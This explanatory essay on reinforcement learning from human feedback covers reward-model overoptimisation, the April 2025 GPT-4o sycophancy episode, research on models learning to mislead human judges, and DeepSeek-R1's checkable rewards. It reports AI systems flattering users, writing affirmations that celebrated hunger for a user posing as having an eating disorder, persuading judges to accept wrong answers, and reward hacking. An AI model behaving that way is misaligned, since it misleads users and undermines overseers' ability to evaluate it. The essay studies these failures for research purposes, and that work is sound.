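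The starting policy has a score of 0. Setting each curve's slope to zero gives its peak:

Best-of-n: d = a / 2b

Reinforcement learning: d = exp(a/b − 1)

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.4 in a reinforcement learning run. The gold score peaks at about 1.8, when d is 4.5. It falls back to 0 when d is 12.2, and further training leaves the policy worse than at the start. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. If b were 0.3 instead, the gold score would peak at about 3.1, when d is 10.3.

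Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so policies could train against them for longer and reach better results. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but reusing the same ones four times didn't.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

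Two kinds of error help explain the shape of the curves. One is random error in the proxy. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, the share of any gain in score that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real and half is luck. This luck makes progress slower than it looks, but it doesn't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, such as very long ones that the proxy still rewards for their length.

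The drift penalty didn't solve this, because at any given distance from the starting policy, policies trained with the penalty had about the same gold score as policies trained without it. The penalty worked like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might give a different result. A developer who can't see the gold score therefore still has to decide when to stop, and the safest way is to keep asking people to judge the policy's answers.

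Collecting fresh feedback should help more. Suppose developers divide training into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same, and the distances in each stage add up, the final score rises by b × d × log k. In the example with b at 0.4 and d at 4.5, two stages would add about 1.2 and four would add about 2.5. Gao and colleagues derived this from their curve and didn't test it, but it fits what happened in Pong, where policies needed new comparisons as their play changed.

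The larger policy didn't overoptimise more, unlike the larger networks that learned to stop on the slip road in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, although it gained less because it started better. This comparison covered only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

A bigger limitation is that the gold scores come from a model rather than a person. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top choice among 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it was one about a tornado, which scored −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55. Most people would call it a mistake to score the pothole above the sponge, but the experiment treats the gold score as the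 truth. It therefore measures how well a small model copies a larger one, but not errors in the original judgements, such as approving of the robot that only appeared to grasp an object.

### What has changed since

Later research has mostly confirmed that overoptimisation is a general problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it in RLHF, in methods that choose among finished answers, and even in *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. Overoptimisation can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

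Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the number of comparisons affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a formula that includes this number. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It should help developers decide how much preference data to collect, although the judge in these experiments was still a model rather than a person.

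The results from 2020 to 2022 come from models of the GPT-3 generation, which are much weaker than current ones. Gao and colleagues thought their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that were.

Developers went on to use RLHF for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but human comparisons are no longer the only important source of reward. In 2025, OpenAI still used people's reactions to train GPT-4o, and an update that April made the model flatter its users. Some developers now also have AI models grade answers against written criteria. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without a learned reward model, because it had found that using one in large-scale reinforcement learning could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek could do without one because a program could check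 the answers to its training problems, but a program can't check a summary of a Reddit post in that way.

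## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: when people's approval misleads

In late April 2025, ChatGPT began to flatter its users. OpenAI had just updated GPT-4o, the language model behind the chatbot, which about 500 million people used every week. The new version also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

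Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, or seeking people's approval in unwanted ways. Some of the reward here came from people rating replies to their own messages, which InstructGPT's labellers did not do.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning for these updates combined reward signals for whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. The behavior the model learned depended on how much weight each signal had.

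The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and changes to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT use stored information about a user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

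Two changes that are harmless separately can cause a failure together, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1 point more than a flattering one, while users' ratings give the flattering answer 1 point more. If the ratings are added with a weight of 0.8, the honest answer still scores 0.2 higher overall. Now suppose memory lets the model praise things the user personally cares about, and the flattering answer's lead in the ratings grows to 1.6. That lead is worth 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28, so the flattering answer scores 0.28 higher overall. Testing either change alone would have shown the honest answer still ahead.

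OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. It's also unclear whether training on user ratings was new. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the ratings as a normal part of training. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, understood that the extra reward was being used for the first time, and thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

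### Why the tests didn't stop the release

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. In an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to the old and new versions, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it.

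Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style, and they didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions outweighed good test results and happy users. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If training has raised users' approval by flattering them, a test of users' approval will show an improvement. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about reward models, that training and evaluation tend to fail together when both rely on human approval.

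OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try updates early. These changes mostly affect how people review a model. People's ratings had helped cause the problem, but people also noticed it. Testers felt vaguely uneasy about the model, and users later complained.

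### How approval becomes flattery

A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer when they read it. They may have liked it because it was good, or because it told them they were right. The reward is the same in both cases, so training reinforces flattery as well as quality. A model can therefore learn to flatter without anyone wanting it to, and without any intention of its own.

Researchers had already found signs of this in the choices of paid labellers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five AI assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.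 When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

To see whether human preferences encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers that labellers had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the labellers' choices. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of those choices. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

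Even a preference that small can matter after training. Suppose two answers differ only in that one agrees with the user, and labellers choose it 56% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its reward is higher by

ln(0.56 / 0.44) ≈ 0.24

With the drift penalty β at 0.1, training to the theoretical optimum would multiply the agreeable answer's probability relative to the other answer's by e²·⁴, or about 11. Even a slight preference among labellers would therefore give the model a strong tendency towards agreeable answers.

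Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers who couldn't look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because the researchers had told a model to agree with the user and picked the highest-scoring of its 4,096 attempts.

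Choosing the best of up to 32 answers with Claude 2's reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to adjust its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so the researchers concluded that human preferences were only part of the cause.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

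*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models to find the stage at which sycophancy begins. The versions ranged from models that had only learned to predict text to finished assistants. The text predictors rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did drop answers. When the objection named an alternative, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Further training includes imitating written answers as well as learning from preferences, so the result doesn't show that raters' choices alone cause sycophancy.

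Sycophancy may not have a single remedy either. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. The models' answers were so similar that a classifier reading them could identify the kind only 57.8% of the time. But the three kinds had completely separable internal patterns from the network's 14th layer onwards. A fix that suppresses one kind could therefore leave the others in place.

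*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites findings from 2025 that models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time and supported either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose version they were given.

There is less evidence about the effects on users. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) cites a study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues whose title states its conclusion: *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. If flattery does make people more dependent on a chatbot, they may use it more, which would again mislead a company that treats heavy use as a sign of quality.

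Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found that researchers measure sycophancy in five main ways but don't test whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Sycophancy is also hard to separate from related behaviour. For example, changing an answer after an objection is reasonable if the user probably knows better, so counting changed answers can overstate sycophancy.

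### Wrong answers that look right

Besides flattering people, a model can also win their approval by making a wrong answer more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using tasks where they knew the correct answers.

In one task, a model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. In the other task, a model wrote short programs. The researchers rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with only a few simple tests.

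The researchers then asked people to judge answers from before and after training, without saying which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
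|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, readers did worse than chance. They still used the full three minutes, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so neither group had become lazier.

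Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Training also made the generated programs harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its human judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the judge's first test.

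### Did the experiment resemble commercial training?

Wen and colleagues presented their results as a consequence of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to a few hundred during training. GPT-4o estimated that 86–88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage.

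When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then used a newer model, gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing information therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the fall in accuracy also depended on something else in the original set-up.

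This follow-up repeated only one of the three experiments and used no human judges, so it doesn't show how often people would accept the corrected model's mistakes. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs. But Chandna and colleagues say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of their critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

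The same version includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that popular training software often shortens its inputs, and that hiding the passage imitates raters who have no time to check it. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, but the people in their study did have the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate.

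The question-answering results are best read as a warning about rewards that contain almost no information about correctness. Competent developers would normally give a reward model the material it needs to judge answers, but they can't when the labellers have no idea which answer is right. The reward may then measure only persuasiveness. The GPT-4o update is better evidence about commercial training, but it shows a model becoming too agreeable rather than better at defending mistakes. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in real products, but they doubt that the experiment is good evidence about feedback from paid annotators, who have less reason to reward flattery.

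### Which problems better practice can solve

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF into those that better methods could address and those they consider fundamental, which would need something other than RLHF to overcome fully. They describe the boundary as soft. Their main examples concerning human raters are:

| Better practice could address | Fundamental |
|---|---|
| Raters are tired, rushed or careless | Some work is too hard for raters to judge |
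| Raters can't see everything relevant | People can be misled |
| Raters don't represent the people affected | One reward can't represent people who disagree |
| A few raters sabotage the data | Better feedback costs more, so there is less of it |

The robot that fooled its raters with its gripper belongs in the left column, because a better view solved the problem. Sycophancy belongs in both columns, because choosing raters carefully can reduce it but can't remove the reward for misleading them when they can't tell what is true.

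Whether raters score answers or compare them also matters. In an example adapted from Casper and colleagues, every rater gives pleasant advice a score of 1. Blunt advice gets 10 from the 40% who see its value and 0 from the rest. The blunt advice averages 4, but 60% of comparisons favour the pleasant advice. Scores would capture the difference in averages, but people find it hard to score consistently.

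Most of what went wrong in April 2025 belongs in the left column. OpenAI could reduce the weight of users' ratings, add a test and listen to its testers. It discovered the problem quickly because the flattery was obvious. A model that agreed with people only when they were unlikely to notice could have passed the same review and stayed in use.

### Better raters, more time and help from AI

Expert raters are an obvious improvement, and OpenAI's testers did sense a problem that its A/B test didn't show, but expertise has limits. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study had relevant experience, yet nine out of ten made more mistakes judging the model's output after it was trained. Experts also can't help when the work is too hard for any available expert to judge.

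More time helps with some tasks. The correct answers in the passage-reading task came from groups of three to five people without a time limit. But Casper and colleagues cite a study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. Finding an unknown number of errors is harder than choosing between two answers, because a checker never knows whether any errors remain. Time also costs money, so developers with a fixed budget get fewer judgements if they pay for more time on each one.

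Another approach is to have an AI model point out possible mistakes for a person to check. Someone who would have missed a false claim in a summary may be able to confirm the error once they know where to look. Wen and colleagues cite work on this by Saunders and colleagues and a 2024 paper by McAleese and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They add that Saunders and colleagues, unlike most researchers working on ways to help raters, tested their method on subtle, misleading errors.

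In a related method, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The results have been mixed, as the titles of two papers show: *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions* (2022) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). In both methods, the person still has to decide which claims to believe. If developers train the critic on raters' approval, it may also learn to raise objections that sound convincing but are wrong.

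Changing the reward model's prompt may help. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation shown to Claude 2's reward model, it selected less sycophantic answers. This takes almost no extra work, but it can't supply facts the model lacks. Automatic detection has been less successful. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the model they studied.

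People could also give feedback later, after they have seen the results of an answer. Someone who was delighted to hear that their business plan was brilliant may feel differently a year later. After the April update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage praise that people soon regret, but satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a person who never discovers a mistake may stay satisfied. Judging answers by later outcomes also brings back the credit assignment problem, because a business can fail for many reasons besides bad advice. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating hindsight instead of waiting for it, which saves time but makes the feedback depend on the accuracy of the simulation.

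Where the correct answers are known, developers can reward correctness directly. Wen and colleagues tried this on both of their tasks. Correctness improved, and people accepted fewer wrong answers than after training on the imperfect rewards. The programmers' confidence also became a better guide to whether a program worked. In the passage-reading task, however, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, not the argument for it. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and readers often said they weren't sure.

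## DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers in a small experiment. DeepSeek did the same at a far larger scale, and its results are the best evidence against the argument that complex behaviour needs human judges.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a language model called R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained on problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. A program rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Nobody showed it how to solve the problems or judged its solutions. At the start of training, the model solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. By the end, it solved 77.9%, or 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. Both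 figures are well above the average for human contestants.

An AIME problem can take pages of working, but the answer is always a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can check it instantly. A short check is enough for this complex behaviour, so premise 2 of the argument fails here. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training because it is hard to tell whether they are correct.

The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, and one solution breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait." before restarting the algebra. On the hardest problems in the standard MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

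DeepSeek had skipped the usual first stage of imitating human solutions because it suspected that these would limit what the model tried, partly because people often leave out their checks and second thoughts. Human judges would also have struggled with the volume. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. At a minute per answer, judging them all would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work.

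### Learning from a group of answers

The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), comes from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores them. Each answer then gets an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

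Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model writes 8 answers, of which 2 are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the advantages are:

Right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

Wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

If only one of the 8 answers is right, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. But if all 8 are wrong, or all 8 are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

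R1-Zero could therefore learn only from questions that it sometimes got right. With 16 answers per question, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, the chance is 15%, and at one in a million, it is about 1 in 60,000. At that last rate, the model would almost never receive a reward to learn from, as in Montezuma's Revenge. R1-Zero avoided this problem because its starting model could already solve some of the questions.

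GRPO assigns credit crudely, giving every token in an answer the same advantage. If a correct solution includes a pointless detour, the detour also becomes more likely, and only training on many other answers can correct this. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This is difficult when the model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO doesn't need this network, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO usually needs many more answers to each question. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, carefully tuned PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO, so GRPO's main attraction is that it needs fewer computing resources.

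### When people marked every step

Earlier researchers had relied much more on human labels. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on only the final answer (*outcome-based*) with feedback on each step of the reasoning (*process-based*) for teaching a model to solve school arithmetic problems. For process-based feedback, the researchers used solutions written by people and also paid annotators to find the first major mistake in 1,560 of the model's solutions.

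The two kinds of feedback led to similar numbers of wrong answers. Without a reward model, the error rate was 23.5% for outcome-based training and 22.3% for imitating human solutions. The reasoning behind correct answers differed more. When a model learned from final answers alone, 12.4% of its correct answers contained at least one faulty step, even after a reward model helped choose among 96 attempts. The best process-based method reduced this to 3.8%. These figures are rough. The 12.4% could be as low as 2.1% or as high as 22.8%, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to find a mistake.

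Uesato and colleagues also found that human labels for each step were partly replaceable. They trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with whether those answers were right. Reinforcement learning against this reward model reduced faulty reasoning to 5.5%. This approach may work unusually well on arithmetic problems, because a wrong step in them usually leads to a wrong answer.

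Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to MATH problems for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step was right, then multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with ten steps, each 95% likely to be right, would score 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

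Lightman and colleagues used these scores to pick the best of many solutions to each problem, and the chosen solutions were correct for 78.2% of a set of 500 problems. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, the same method got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% when a reward model trained on final answers picked the solution and 61.3% when they took the most common answer. The step labels helped to identify good solutions, but the researchers didn't use them to train the model that wrote the solutions.

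R1-Zero later solved 95.9% of the same 500 problems without any step labels and without a reward model to choose among its attempts, so a model can evidently get high scores without people marking each step. The comparison doesn't show that step labels are useless, because R1-Zero also had a newer starting model. DeepSeek's ordinary chatbot, built on the same starting model, scored 90.2%.

DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps but abandoned the approach. It explains why in the supplement to the Nature version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. In general reasoning, it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins, and harder to judge whether a step is correct. Using a learned model as the judge can also lead to reward hacking.

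A model trained this way can still reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. R1-Zero's science questions offered four to eight choices, so a blind guess would be right between an eighth and a quarter of the time, and the reward would then reinforce whatever reasoning came before the guess. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding results isn't enough to make a model's reasoning checkable, or to ensure that its answer depends on that reasoning. This matters a lot to students and to anyone who reads the reasoning to find out whether a system is safe, though it matters little to someone who needs only the answer.

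### Why DeepSeek brought people back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and at answering open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore went back to the same starting model and trained R1 in four stages:

1. It imitated a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It practised on checkable problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
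3. It imitated about 800,000 examples, of which roughly 600,000 involved reasoning and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. It practised on a mixture of checkable problems and general requests, with reward models scoring helpfulness and harmlessness.

For the first stage, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style. A language model used these examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. In the third stage, annotators also checked the accuracy of answers to tasks other than reasoning problems. DeepSeek explains in its supplement that the readable style was mainly a product decision, because users find reasoning more engaging when it is in the first person. DeepSeek also warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

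The scores after each stage show what the additions achieved:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1, stage 1 | R1, stage 2 | R1, stage 3 | R1, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Imitating readable examples made the model much better than R1-Zero at following instructions but worse at mathematics, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then reversed most of the decline in mathematics but did not improve the model's responses to open-ended requests. Those responses improved most in the final stage, when DeepSeek added rewards for helpfulness.

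The judgements behind the helpfulness reward came from DeepSeek's chatbot V3, which compared each pair of answers four times in random order. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of the winning and losing answers, so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to favour long ones. The ArenaHard test also uses an AI judge, and DeepSeek used that test's prompt format to collect V3's comparisons. Some of the rise in the ArenaHard score to 92.3 may therefore reflect preferences that AI judges share, much as OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o measured the same approval that training had rewarded.

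Keeping to one language needed even less human judgement. A person had to decide that mixing languages was a fault, because the original reward gave full marks to a mixed-language solution with the right answer. A program could then calculate the new reward, which was the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the intended language. DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model that it had trained on R1's output. The reward kept language mixing under control, whereas without it the mixing kept increasing. Mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning that they can read.

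The helpfulness reward caused more trouble. In a training run of about 700 steps, the reward model's score rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking, which is plausible. But DeepSeek doesn't report whether people found the answers less helpful, so the result could also be a trade-off between pleasing users and solving programming problems. To limit the risk, the company used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

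*DeepSeek-R1* states that reliable rewards are difficult to build for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up pure reinforcement learning, the method used for R1-Zero, remains an open challenge on those tasks. For these tasks, DeepSeek had people create examples for the model to imitate, then limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. The company reached this view after trying to use as little human labelling as it could, so its view is good evidence for the weaker reading of premise 2, that for some tasks nobody can write a reward that stays reliable.

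### How much the starting model could already do

R1-Zero's starting model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code, so people had supplied millions of worked solutions before reinforcement learning began. Some of the web pages also contained answers from OpenAI's models, and the starting model may have learned some reasoning from those.

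To check whether reinforcement learning depended on copying an earlier reasoning model, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released before OpenAI's first reasoning model came out. The resulting model solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-following version, so copying was evidently not essential. The starting model still had to be capable. DeepSeek's first attempts, with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, failed because the answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate.

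Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, uses *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training adds abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than the starting model even when both have many attempts.

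Suppose a test has two problems, and the starting model solves one of them 50% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After training, it always solves the first and never the second:

| | One attempt (pass@1) | 128 attempts (pass@128) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26% | 96% |
| After training | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. Training often raised pass@1, but the starting models could already produce the correct answers when given 128 or 1,024 attempts, and training sometimes reduced the number of problems the models could solve in that many attempts.

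Lucky guesses could inflate such results. Random guessing on an AIME problem has a 64% chance of hitting the right answer within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues guarded against this by checking some mathematical solutions by hand and by including programming problems, where a random guess is almost never right. A harder objection to answer is that pass@1,024 has little practical meaning unless someone can pick out the correct answer. Without a checker, raising a 2% success rate to 90% is still a large gain.

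*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making simple steps more reliable can create new abilities. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will get all ten right about 35% of the time. The model may never have produced such a solution before, although every step was familiar. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as new.

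A *curriculum*, which orders problems from easy to hard, is one way to make use of this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems beyond a model's reach give it no reward to learn from, so something outside the reward has to bring them closer. Salimans and Chen did this for Montezuma's Revenge by starting practice near the end of a demonstration.

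By October 2026 the question was still open. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites findings that models can already check their work and backtrack before reinforcement learning, and that the training mainly teaches them when to do so. In one study it describes, starting a model's answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning.

### Improvement from random rewards

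Some models improve even when the reward is meaningless. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another Alibaba model, at random. Its accuracy on the 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the improvement on this test didn't depend on checking answers.

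One possible explanation is *clipping*, GRPO's limit on how much a single batch of answers can change the policy. Suppose the limit is a 20% rise in probability. A token with a probability of 0.05 can then rise only to 0.06, while one at 0.9 could rise to 1.08, which is above the maximum of 1, so the limit never restricts its rise. Random rewards raise and lower token probabilities equally often, but the limit restricts unlikely tokens more, so the model's existing tendencies grow stronger. Qwen2.5-Math already tended to reason in the style of computer code, and strengthening that tendency may have improved its results.

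Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and Llama and another model family, OLMo 2, improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards.

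Researchers disagree about both explanations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data was uncontaminated, and that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers randomised the rewards and also replaced the questions with random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came first, so even a prompt can draw out an ability that the reward does not measure.

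These experiments are a reason not to credit the reward with every gain, especially on tests older than the model. They cast less doubt on DeepSeek's result. The finished R1 solved 75% of AIME 2025, a contest held after its training, so it can't simply have memorised the answers. And even if the model learned most of its reasoning methods from people's writing, reinforcement learning still made those methods reliable without anyone judging the solutions.

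### Could experience replace human judgement?

Some researchers expect this approach to spread well beyond mathematics. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton propose that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities people call intelligence. A squirrel that maximises food, for example, has to perceive, remember and plan. R1-Zero fits this idea fairly well, because a reward for right answers made checking and backtracking more common without anyone asking for them. But the proposal is about where abilities come from, not how to choose a reward that would get a table cleaned to its owner's liking.

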